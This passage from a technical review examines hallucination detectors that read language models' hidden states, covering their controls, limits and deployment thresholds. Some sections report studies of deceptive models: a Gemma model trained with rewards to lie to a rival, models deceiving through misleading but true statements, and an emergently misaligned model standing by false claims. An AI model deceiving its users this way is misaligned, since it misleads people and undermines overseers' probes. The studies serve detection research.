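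This correction does not require labels. Placing the threshold at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid, also gave 81%. Showing the model four worked examples gave the same accuracy, moving the average margin almost exactly to zero and leaving the ranking largely unchanged. The right threshold depends on the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, question wording and answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero.

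The probe's advantage shrank in larger models:

| | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

At 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than the margin's. The model's written answers were less accurate because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO, and no longer because of the threshold. Limiting the model to those two words fixed this.

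Adjusting the threshold does not fix every failure. When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one arrangement. The model had apparently assigned the letters the wrong meanings, so it ranked nearly every pair backwards. The probe also remained more accurate than the corrected margin in the 4B model, at 90% against 81%.

Part of the probe's success came from how plausible the conclusions sounded. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, making it impossible to tell whether a conclusion followed, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817. For example, false conclusions often contained a negation, which made them sound less natural. When false conclusions instead kept the same words but swapped who did what to whom, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The probe therefore did detect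 a judgement about logic, but that judgement explains only part of its overall AUROC.

They removed this shortcut in a second task, where an ant follows a list of moves on a grid and the model has to check a stated final position. Each false position was the true end of another path, so a probe given only the position scored 0.500. For paths of four to six moves, the small model's margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, which suggests the model had not worked out the answer. For paths of two or three moves, they scored 0.59 and 0.70. The probe's advantage was larger here than in the logic task, so the margin does not always contain most of the available information.

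Other comparisons also find that hidden states add information beyond output scores, though the amount varies. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, adding them to a classifier that used only the output raised AUROC by 0.002 to 0.004 on the identifier task. On multiple-choice questions, the gain was 0.03 for Qwen and 0.06 for Llama. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tested 14 models and found that controlling for the model's confidence in its output removed 60% of a probe's signal on average. Output scores could not recover the rest, and how much remained depended on the model's architecture and training.

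### Hidden knowledge or a misplaced threshold

The strongest evidence that models know more than they express comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They measure a model's knowledge of a fact by how well a score ranks possible answers to one question:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

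They call knowledge hidden if a score based on hidden states gives a higher $K$ than any score based on the model's output. They used about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, books' authors, products' manufacturers and musicians' record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and another language model marked the answers. The internal score was a linear probe. The external scores were the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

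The probe had the highest $K$ for all three models, on average 40% higher than the best external score in relative terms. For example, if the best external score ranked 60% of pairs correctly, a 40% gap would mean the probe ranked 84% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B and only 14% for Llama 3 8B.

A misplaced threshold can't explain this result, because adding the same amount to every answer's score would leave their order, and therefore $K$, unchanged. Nor can question difficulty, because each comparison is between answers to the same question. AUROC also doesn't depend on the threshold, so the finding should instead be compared with the difference in AUROC between Villuri and colleagues' probe and their logit margin. That difference was much smaller, at 0.076 for the smallest model and 0.008 for the largest.

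Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. In the logic task, everything the model needs is in the prompt, whereas Gekhman and colleagues' questions require it to recall obscure facts. A model may store such a fact too weakly to affect its output much. This would fit their finding that, for 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

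The gap may also arise partly because the probe was trained on labeled answers to questions of the same four kinds, while none of the external scores were trained on labels. The probe could have learned what the dataset's right answers tend to look like, such as how complete a person's name is. This is a particular concern when the model never produced the right answer, because the experimenters then added it from the dataset. A classifier trained on the same labels, using the answer's wording and the model's output probabilities, would be a fairer comparison.

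*Revealing economic facts* (2025) provides further evidence of hidden knowledge in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. A linear model trained on hidden states with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics. A version trained only on labels for other statistics also beat the written answers, so the improvement is unlikely to come entirely from labels correcting a consistent bias, such as written estimates that are always too high.

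Armstrong and colleagues first argued, in *Correctness Is a Direction*, that models represent the right answer internally but fail to pass it on to the output. With Qwen2.5 7B, their mean-shift direction chose the right answer to 80% of science questions, compared with 48% for the model's own probabilities. They later changed their conclusion and retitled the paper *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. The new version covers 12 models and reports that the direction did worse than the best lettered output in all 36 comparisons, with TruthfulQA as the exception.

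The new baseline seems to explain the reversal. The first version's baseline scored each answer by the probability per token of its text after the question. That probability depends on how common a phrase is as well as whether it is correct, and the prompt did not include the other options. The new baseline, lettered output, lists the options as A, B, C and D and asks for a letter, which lets the model compare them and removes most of the effect of wording. The hidden states did contain information about the right answer, as the first version claimed, but a better prompt made more of it available in the output. TruthfulQA may be an exception because its questions invite misconceptions that the models have learned, so a clearer prompt would not help much.

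### Controls for a credible test

No single control rules out every shortcut. A credible test of a detector needs several:

- **Answers and labels.** The model under test should write the answers. People should check a sample of the labels, since both word overlap and a language-model judge can introduce errors that a detector then learns.
- **Separate questions.** All answers to a question should be in the same part of the data. If the questions follow templates, whole templates should be kept out of training, as Villuri and colleagues did with logical structures.
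- **Baselines with equal access to labels.** The researcher should train simple classifiers on the answer's length and format, on the question's subject and difficulty, and on the model's output probabilities. For yes-or-no tasks, these should include the logit margin, with a fitted threshold if the comparison is about accuracy.
- **Added value.** A detector's AUROC should be compared with that of the best baseline, and with that of a classifier that combines the two. The gain from the combination, with a confidence interval, measures what hidden states contribute.
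- **Missing information.** The researcher should remove the source, the premises or the question and run the detector again. If the score barely changes, the detector does not depend on whether the answer fits them.
- **A second model.** Running the same text through another model, as Ashuach and colleagues did with questions, tests whether the signal is specific to the writer.
- **Faithful implementations.** Before reporting that an older method fails, the researcher should reproduce its published result on the original data. The layer, the direction of the score and any other settings should be fixed before the final test.

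## What an activation score cannot establish about truth

A detector could pass every control for length, wording and output scores and still rate a false answer as reliable. This is because its score depends only on the model's internal activity, while the truth of most answers depends on facts outside the model. The score usually matches the truth when the model has learned from accurate text, which is why it can be useful. It can be wrong when the facts have changed since training, when the training data contain errors, or when the model relies on a strong but misleading association.

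### The argument from unchanged hidden states

Suppose a model's training data end in March, when Anna Berg is the mayor of a small town. In May, Carl Dahl replaces her. One user asks the model in April who the mayor is, another asks the same question in June, and both get the answer "Anna Berg", which is true in April and false in June. But the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the text are the same both times, so the hidden states and any score computed from them are also the same.

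The general argument has the same steps. Let $W$ be the weights, $x$ the question and answer, $h$ the hidden states and $s$ the score. The detector's formula, $g$, includes whatever labels or reference data went into building it:

$$h = F(W, x), \qquad s = g(h)$$

1. The hidden states depend only on the weights and the text.
2. The score depends only on the hidden states.
3. Whether the answer is true also depends on the world.
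4. The world can differ in a way that makes the answer true or false without changing the weights or the text.
5. The score is then the same in both cases, so wherever the threshold is, the detector is wrong in one of them.

A score can therefore correlate with truth without guaranteeing that an answer is true. The argument applies to any formula $g$, whether it uses spread, distance or a learned direction. It also applies to detectors that compare repeated answers, since the probability of each answer depends only on the weights and the prompt.

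Adding the date to the prompt doesn't solve the problem. The hidden states in June may then differ from those in April, and a model that has learned how often mayors change might become less certain as time passes. But if the town had re-elected Berg in May, a user asking in June would have typed exactly the same words, date included, and the answer "Anna Berg" would have been true.

Adding a news report about the election helps because the text then includes a reported result, and the detector can respond to a conflict between the report and the answer. However, the report could be wrong, and the hidden states would be the same whether it was or not, so the detector can establish only that the answer conflicts with the report.

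### What the argument leaves possible

None of this prevents a detector from being highly accurate. If $p(h)$ is the share of answers with hidden states $h$ that are true, the best a detector can do is to accept them when $p(h)$ is above one half and reject them otherwise. Its accuracy is then:

$$\text{highest possible accuracy} = \text{average of } \max\big(p(h),\, 1-p(h)\big)$$

When the training data closely match the facts, $p(h)$ can be close to 0 or 1 for most answers, and the limit is close to 100%.

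A detector can also have high accuracy and still miss every error. Suppose a model names the mayors of 1,000 towns correctly as of March, and 50 of the towns have since changed mayor. A detector that flags nothing classifies 95% of the answers correctly but misses all 50 errors. If neither the weights nor the text contain any clue about which towns changed, no score can rank the 50 wrong answers above the others except by luck, so its expected AUROC is 0.5. If the model has learned which towns hold yearly elections, a score could do better by marking those answers as riskier, but it still could not distinguish the elections the mayor lost from those the mayor won.

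The argument also doesn't apply to every kind of answer. The product of 46 and 53 doesn't depend on facts outside the text, so a model that can multiply has everything it needs to check the answer 2438. A model can also check whether a source supports a response without outside facts, because both are part of the text. Detectors can still fail on these tasks, but only because the model did not work out the answer or the detector did not extract it. This is one reason to expect activation scores to be better at testing whether a summary follows its source than whether it is true.

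The same limitation applies to people. Someone who last read the news in March would also believe that Berg is the mayor, and studying their brain would not reveal the election result.

### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

The mayor's case involves a fact the model never had a chance to learn. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, studied errors about facts that may well be in the training data. They argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned about the subject, and that such recall can lead to false answers as well as true ones.

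Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", although the right answer is Honolulu. They call this an associated hallucination, a false answer produced by a strong but misleading learned association with the subject. An unassociated hallucination makes little use of anything the model has learned about the subject, as when a model with no information about a person called Brenda Johnston gives "Portland" as her birthplace.

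They give "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as an example of the same association leading to a correct answer. That statement is also false, since Obama studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and later taught in Chicago. The mistake doesn't affect the experiments, but it shows how easily people make errors by association too.

To sort real errors into the two classes, Cheang and colleagues used 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. They ran each prompt twice, the second time blocking the attention that carries information from the person's name to the last token. They then measured how much the probabilities of the possible next tokens changed, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities before and after blocking, and $M$ is their average, it is:

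$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

With only two possible tokens, changing their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9 gives a divergence of 0.37, while changing them from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.4 and 0.6 gives 0.005. An error counts as associated if its divergence is above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

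Cheang and colleagues then tested how well several methods separate each class of error from correct answers. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3 8B.

| Method | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden states of the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
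| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

All five methods detect unassociated hallucinations well, but none reliably detects associated ones. Comparing five sampled answers gave the same pattern, with AUROCs of 0.84 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.62 for associated ones. Results were similar for Mistral 7B.

The last row suggests that the probes detect unassociated hallucinations partly by picking out obscure subjects. Popularity, measured by monthly views of the person's Wikipedia page, scores nearly as well as the probes without any access to the model. In the least popular group, 94% of the answers were unassociated hallucinations, 1% were associated hallucinations and 5% were correct. In the most popular group, the figures were 34%, 14% and 52%. Associated hallucinations are much more common on well-known subjects, which people probably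 ask about more often.

By layer 25 of 32, the last-token hidden states for different prompts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations, and about 0.2 for both associated hallucinations and correct answers. When the model uses little information about the person, the hidden states mostly reflect the wording that the prompts share, so they stay close together. Many label-free detectors are based on the assumption that errors have more widely spread hidden states. This result shows that the assumption can't hold for every way of measuring spread, but it doesn't directly contradict those detectors, because they measure spread within a single response or among answers to one question.

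Cheang and colleagues also tried to teach Llama to decline questions it would get wrong. They trained it on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations, with refusals replacing the wrong answers, and on 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. The trained model refused 82% of new prompts of the unassociated kind but only 28% of the associated kind. It refused about the same share, 29.5%, of prompts it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated hallucinations instead raised the refusal rate for associated prompts only to 33%.

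The sorting method explains part of the contrast, because it labels errors "associated" if they depend on the subject's name at least as much as a typical correct answer does. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that similar attention patterns are therefore unsurprising, and they rely on the other measurements for support. The cut-off also divides a continuous range, so the two classes are not sharply distinct kinds of error.

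The best probe did better than guessing even on associated hallucinations, so the hidden states contain something besides recall. That probe used the last layer, and other studies have often found middle layers more informative, so a probe on a middle layer might score above 0.69. The experiments covered only two models and short factual prompts. They are good evidence that a probe's average score can hide a class of errors it mostly misses, but weaker evidence that no probe could detect those errors.

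### Errors that resemble right answers

Some researchers have tried to predict from geometry alone which errors a detector will miss. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, divides hallucinations into three types. In the first, the answer stays close to the question and ignores the supplied source. In the second, the answer contains invented content foreign to the topic. In the third, the wrong answer shares its vocabulary, names and sentence structure with the right one. For example, "Sydney" and "Canberra" are equally natural replies to a question about Australia's capital. Marín predicts that angles between text embeddings can't separate errors of this third type from correct answers.

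These embeddings come from sentence encoders, separate models that turn a whole text into one vector, rather than from a language model's hidden states. Training places related texts close together, whether or not they are true. Marín's main score compares the direction from a question to its answer with the average direction for true answers. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC was 0.54, close to guessing. The cosine similarity between question and answer had an AUROC of 0.37, so false answers tended to be closer to the questions than true ones.

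The prediction is a hypothesis, as Marín says. A logistic regression trained on the embeddings reached 0.73, which appears to contradict the prediction. Marín attributes the score to style, because the true answers in TruthfulQA tend to be longer and more hedged, but does not test this explanation on answers matched for style. If the explanation is right, the same difference in style could also inflate the scores of probes on hidden states.

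Marín also had a non-expert answer 212 questions from memory and paired each answer with a correct one of similar length. The detector had to pick the correct answer from each pair, so guessing would give 50%. It chose correctly 57% of the time on topics such as programming, where answers follow a standard form, and 88% of the time on topics that require explaining how something works. One wrong answer said the SQL command GROUP BY divides a query between computers, but it used the right technical vocabulary and format. An answer that said the gene-editing tool CRISPR corrects protein folding was easier to detect because it used vocabulary from another part of biology.

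This undetectable class does not carry over directly to hidden states. A sentence encoder has little need to represent which city is Australia's capital, but a language model must represent it to predict text about Australia well. Probes on hidden states have scored far higher on TruthfulQA. Still, the results for associated hallucinations suggest a similar weakness, since a wrong answer that the model strongly associates with the subject is also hard for probes to detect.

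### Truth, belief, likelihood, plausibility and recall

A score that separates true answers from false ones in a test may be measuring a different property that usually accompanies truth. Each of the following can differ from it:

| Property | Meaning | A false statement that can have it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The model relies on the statement when it reasons or acts | "Anna Berg is the mayor", after the election |
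| Likelihood | The model gives the words a high probability | "The Earth is flat", which is a common phrase |
| Plausibility | The statement has the form and content of a good answer | "Sydney is the capital of Australia" |
| Recall | The model draws on something it has learned about the subject | "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" |

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, used negation to test whether probes detect truth. They trained probes like those of Azaria and Mitchell on three late layers of LLaMA 30B, then tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half the statements were true, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5. The table gives the range of accuracies over the three layers.

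| Test | Science statements | Company statements |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements on a new topic | 0.81–0.83 | 0.72–0.77 |
| Negated statements, with no negations in training | 0.37–0.41 | 0.43–0.56 |
| Negated statements, with negations on the other topic in training | 0.53–0.60 | 0.57–0.63 |

On negated science statements, the probes were wrong more often than right. They had apparently learned a property that correlates with truth only in ordinary statements. Adding the original science statements and negated statements about companies to the training data improved their accuracy only slightly.

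Later probes handle negation much better. *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes a classifier that distinguishes simple true statements from simple false ones with 94% accuracy, and Marks and Tegmark's Llama 2 probes also worked on negated statements. So the original failure does not show that models lack a representation of truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann also raise a conceptual objection that better probes don't remove. Researchers can only train a probe on statements they can label with confidence, which excludes disputed and ambiguous ones. Among the remaining statements, truth nearly coincides with many other properties, such as "true and easy to verify online", "true or found in textbooks" and "accepted by scientists". A probe that detected any of these would do well in the test. More varied data can rule out some of them, as negated statements did, but to rule out "accepted by scientists",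 researchers would need statements that they know scientists are wrong about.

### What a model treats as true

A probe may not measure what a model believes, let alone what is true. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with a person who forecasts stock prices from an uncle's advice. The uncle is always wrong, so the person predicts the opposite and is always right. The forecasts rely entirely on the uncle's advice but don't represent his beliefs, because he still invests according to his own predictions. Similarly, a probe could extract accurate information from hidden states even if the model uses that information differently or not at all. To attribute a belief to the model, researchers also need evidence that the model uses the information, for instance from steering experiments.

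Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared what models say with how a truth probe scores it. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 historical characters, some of them real people such as Darwin. The fine-tuned model answered in character 98% of the time when asked who it was. They also gave the probe false statements that the characters would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. Fine-tuning changed what the model said, but it raised the scores of these statements by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

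A different kind of training had a much larger effect. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly in many other situations. In a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained this way, the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28. When researchers wrote false claims into the model's responses and then challenged it, it stood by the claims 56% of the time, and it reasoned from them when answering 82% of follow-up questions. The scores changed although the truth of the claims did not, which is the reverse of the mayor's case.

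These results fit the view that truth probes measure something like belief. But Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" only as shorthand for probe scores and behaviour, and they note that the probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. Either way, a high score for "true" describes the model and does not establish that the statement is true.

Some statements are neither believed nor disbelieved. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, define three cases in terms of what a model has learned, $K$. A statement $\phi$ is true for the model if $K$ gives it enough support, false if $K$ gives its negation enough support, and neither if both fall short of their thresholds:

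$$P(\phi \mid K) < \zeta \quad\text{and}\quad P(\lnot\phi \mid K) < \xi$$

To represent the third case, they invented names and wrote statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They tested probes on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Probes trained only on true and false statements often classified the invented ones as true or false with high confidence, even with a procedure that allowed a "neither" result. A probe with a separate output for each class did much better.

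This probe's directions for "true" and "false" were also not opposites. Their effective rank averaged 1.93, whereas a single axis would give 1. A low truth score is therefore not the same as a high falsehood score, and may only mean that the model has no relevant knowledge.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also point out that the labels in such studies reflect what people know. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau has no basis for rejecting the statement. A probe trained to call it false would learn the researchers' judgement rather than the model's. Their own probe partly has the same problem, because its labels for true and false statements also come from databases. Its third class consists entirely of invented names, so the probe may partly detect unusual words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say these examples need further validation.

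### Labels that always coincide

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates in a simple game how a probe can seem to measure one property while its training labels fit another equally well. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model is supposed to report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival:

| Who asks | Secret value | Prescribed answer |
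|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe only on questions from allies, using the secret value as the label. The prescribed answer would provide exactly the same labels, so the training data can't reveal which of the two the probe detects. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for them must add up to 1:

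$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{secret value}}$$

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it deceived rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret value when a rival asked. This low score does not establish that the model had learned to hide the truth, because the same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, and a new probe trained on both allies and rivals recovered the secret value perfectly from the same hidden states.

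Testing a probe on more examples of the same kind does not show which property it detects. In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, two probes both classified new questions from allies perfectly. When rivals asked the same questions, one probe had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

The game is much simpler than detecting factual errors. The prompt contains the secret value, so the successful probe may simply read a stored copy of it. That probe also had about twice as many training examples as the probe trained on allies, which may have helped. Aliasing doesn't always make a probe fail, either. In two models that gave rivals the same value every time, probes trained on allies still scored 0.82 and 0.97. The experiment does establish that a high score in one setting does not identify the property the probe measures.

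The mayor's case has the same structure. Until May, "Berg is the mayor" and "the training data name Berg as the mayor" are both true, so labels collected before then can't distinguish the two properties. Labels from June would separate them. Additional labels solve the problem in Jayabahu's game because the hidden states contain the secret value, but they can't solve it for the election because neither the weights nor the prompt contains the result. A probe could learn from the new labels to classify "Berg is the mayor" as false, but it still couldn't identify the winners of elections in other towns.

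### Theorems about automated detection

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a detector could work in principle. In their theorems, which don't involve hidden states, each possible world is represented by the set of statements true in it. An adversary picks the real world from a list of possible worlds and picks the set of statements a model can produce. The detector then receives the true statements one at a time and may check whether the model can produce any given statement. After each step, it guesses whether the model hallucinates, meaning that it can produce at least one false statement. The detector succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point onwards.

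The first theorem is that a detector given only true statements can succeed if and only if those statements are enough to eventually identify the real world. Results from the 1960s to 1980s on learning languages from examples imply that this is rarely possible.

Suppose the model can produce statements numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are true or only the first few are. The adversary shows statement 1 over and over. If only statement 1 is true, the model hallucinates, so a successful detector must eventually guess that it does. The adversary then repeats statement 2 until the detector guesses this again, then statement 3, and continues this way forever. Every statement eventually appears, so all of them are true and the model never hallucinates. Yet the detector guesses infinitely many times that the model hallucinates, so it never settles on the correct answer.

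Karbasi and colleagues wrongly claim that detection is impossible in their example, although their theorem doesn't depend on the example. The possible sets of true statements are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, and so on. A detector can eventually identify the right set by taking the greatest common divisor of the numbers shown so far.

Access to hidden states would not help identify which statements are true in the case with numbered statements, because the model is the same whichever ones are true. Actual models are different because their training data come from the world they are asked about, and this connection makes useful detectors possible.

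The second theorem shows that a detector can succeed for any list of possible worlds if it also sees false statements labelled as false, provided the statements can be numbered. The detector reports that the model hallucinates once it has seen a statement labelled false that the model can produce. Until then, it reports that the model does not hallucinate.

This requires very strong assumptions. Every possible statement must eventually appear with a correct label, and the facts must never change. There is also no limit on how long success may take. If the first false statement the model can produce is number one million on the list, the detector wrongly reports 999,999 times that the model never hallucinates, and nothing indicates that this verdict is premature. Even when the detector succeeds, it only determines whether the model ever hallucinates. It can't judge a new answer before receiving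 that answer's label.

Karbasi and colleagues take the result as theoretical support for training with human feedback. That is reasonable as far as the result shows that labelled errors provide information that true examples alone can't. But the method in the proof only looks up labels, whereas a probe has to generalise from a few hundred labels to statements that nobody has labelled, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that this will work. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens if some labels are wrong.

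### Misconceptions and the source of the labels

Cho and colleagues found that Qwen2-7B did no better than guessing when asked to judge answers to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, while a detector built from its hidden states and human labels did very well. If a detector flags a misconception that the model asserts confidently, the detector seems to track the truth independently of the model's own judgments.

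This objection is partly right. The detector worked on questions that were not in its training data, so the labels can't have supplied those answers directly. The hidden states must contain information that distinguishes many misconceptions from facts. That information may come from the language model's training data, which include corrections as well as misconceptions. The model could represent that a claim is a popular myth even when it tends to repeat it.

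But annotators decided which side of this distinction counts as true, so the detector reproduces their mistakes. It applies their judgement to similar questions, which can be very useful, but it isn't an independent check on that judgement.

The detector's success also depends on the model having learned the relevant facts. A detector trained on misconceptions about history and health cannot flag "Anna Berg" in June, however many labels it was trained on, because neither the model nor the labels contain the election result.

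### Interpreting silence and alarms

If a detector raises no alarm, the answer doesn't resemble the errors the detector is known to catch. How reassuring this is depends on how common other errors are. Suppose a detector flagged all 7,381 of Llama's unassociated hallucinations in Cheang and colleagues' experiment and nothing else. Correct answers would make up 71% of the unflagged answers, compared with 29% of all answers. But 1,406 of the 4,912 unflagged answers would still be false, and a user could not tell them from the correct ones by their score.

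An answer that a detector doesn't flag may also mislead without containing anything false. Suppose a seller is asked whether a house has ever flooded and replies, "It hasn't flooded this year." That may be true even if the house flooded in earlier years. A detector that only identifies false statements would not flag this reply, even if it worked perfectly. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some of them reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false.

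An alarm means that the hidden states resemble those of bad answers in the data used to build or test the detector. The answer may be false, but the subject may also be obscure. Even if a model has learned who a little-known person's father is, its hidden states may resemble those it has when guessing, so a correct answer can raise an alarm. The detector may also be responding to a negation, an unusual name or a departure from a prescribed answer.

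An alarm is therefore a reason to check the answer, but not enough to reject it or replace it with the opposite. Neither the alarm nor the hidden states can show whether Berg is still the mayor. Finding out requires the town's records or another source that reflects the election.

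## From score to action in high-stakes deployment

A system can respond to a flagged answer by withholding it, looking up a source, asking a stronger model or sending it to a person for review. An automated agent can stop before it makes a payment. Whether these responses do more good than harm depends on how common errors are, where the threshold is set and which errors the next step can correct. Researchers have tested parts of this process, mostly on benchmark questions and simulated customers. There appears to be no public field trial of an activation-based hallucination detector in a clinic, and it is unclear whether anyone has run one in legal practice.

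### What a flag can trigger

| Response | What goes in | What comes out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the answer | The score | A refusal | Right answers that users never see |
| Retrieve a source | The question and answer | A checked or rewritten answer | A search, extra computation and delay |
| Ask a stronger model | The question | A second answer | The stronger model's computation |
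| Human review | The answer, ideally with sources and doubtful parts marked | An approved, corrected or rejected answer | An expert's time |
| Stop before an action | The proposed action and the conversation so far | Permission, a block or a question to the user | Delay, and valid actions blocked |

Withholding the output takes the fewest resources, but it leaves the user without an answer. A stronger model may have learned more, but it can share the first model's misconceptions and out-of-date facts. Retrieval and human review can supply facts that neither model has learned, such as the result of a recent election. Stopping an action matters most when the action is hard to undo, and the detector must finish before the action runs.

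Checking an answer against retrieved documents takes additional time after the search. *Token-Level Truth*, from the vLLM project, which develops software for running language models, describes a checker that uses a separate text classifier instead of activations. It takes about 125 milliseconds for documents totaling 4,000 tokens and 365 milliseconds for 16,000. Another classifier saves time by skipping the check for creative, coding and opinion requests, which don't need it.

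A reviewer can check a transcript by listening to the recording again. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański et al., 2026) describes a detector trained on the internal states of Whisper, a speech recognition model that sometimes invents text. On recordings of company earnings calls, the detector caught 67% of the segments with invented text, and 58% of the segments it flagged did contain some. It and two other methods all missed some errors, mostly single words such as "was". One inserted word can matter a great deal in a medical note or a witness statement.

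### How many flags are right

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 500 are wrong. A detector catches 80% of the wrong answers and falsely flags 10% of the right ones:

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The detector catches most errors, but only 30% of the answers it flags are wrong. The error rate is 5% across all answers and 1.2% among the unflagged ones. Withholding every flagged answer would remove 400 errors but also 950 right answers.

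If $\pi$ is the share of all answers that are wrong, $t$ the share of wrong answers that the detector catches and $f$ the share of right answers that it flags, then:

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)f}$$

At an error rate of 1%, only 7.5% of the same detector's flags would be right. AUROC doesn't depend on $\pi$, so it doesn't reflect this. Rathmayr and colleagues saw the effect in the F1 scores of their observer probes. F1 is high only if a detector catches most errors and most of its flags are right. It was 0.76 over all six writers but about 0.40 for the two that made unsupported claims in only about 10% of their responses.

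Real error rates can be even lower. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on a system that 16 primary care clinics in Kenya used in 2024, without an activation-based detector. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found hallucinations in 50 (3.4%). The detector in the worked example would have flagged about 182 of these records, 40 of them correctly.

The average catch rate can also hide a kind of error that the detector mostly misses. Suppose the detector catches only 20% of the errors that come from a strong but misleading association, and these make up half of the 500. It then misses 200 of them and 50 of the others. The error rate among unflagged answers is 2.8%, and four fifths of those errors come from misleading associations. Reviewers who see only flagged answers would see few such errors and might wrongly conclude that they are rare.

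False alarms add up when a detector checks every step of a long task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the example of a detector that wrongly flags 5% of safe steps. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten safe steps is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. A company that wants to interrupt no more than 5% of safe tasks therefore has to set the threshold using the false-alarm rate on whole tasks instead of single steps.

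### Setting a threshold on local data

Scores can shift from one topic to another, so a threshold from a published benchmark may not suit a particular hospital or law firm. It is safer to collect answers to the questions the system will receive in use, have people grade them, and choose the threshold using those graded answers.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) sets the score threshold to accept as many answers as possible while keeping the error rate among accepted answers at or below a target. For example, someone with a target of 5% might sort 1,000 graded answers by score, safest first. If 4% of the first 600 are wrong, 5% of the first 700 and 7% of the first 800, they would set the threshold at the score of the 700th answer.

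They tested this procedure on trivia, biomedical and medical questions with four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Some of their scores, including semantic entropy, measured uncertainty. On biomedical questions, these scores could not bring Ministral 8B's error rate down to 15% without withholding nearly all answers. Confident wrong answers look as safe as right ones, so a stricter threshold doesn't remove them. Adding a probe trained on right and wrong answers generally brought the error rate closer to its target. The clearest exception was semantic entropy on the medical questions, the hardest set, where adding the probe did not reliably help.

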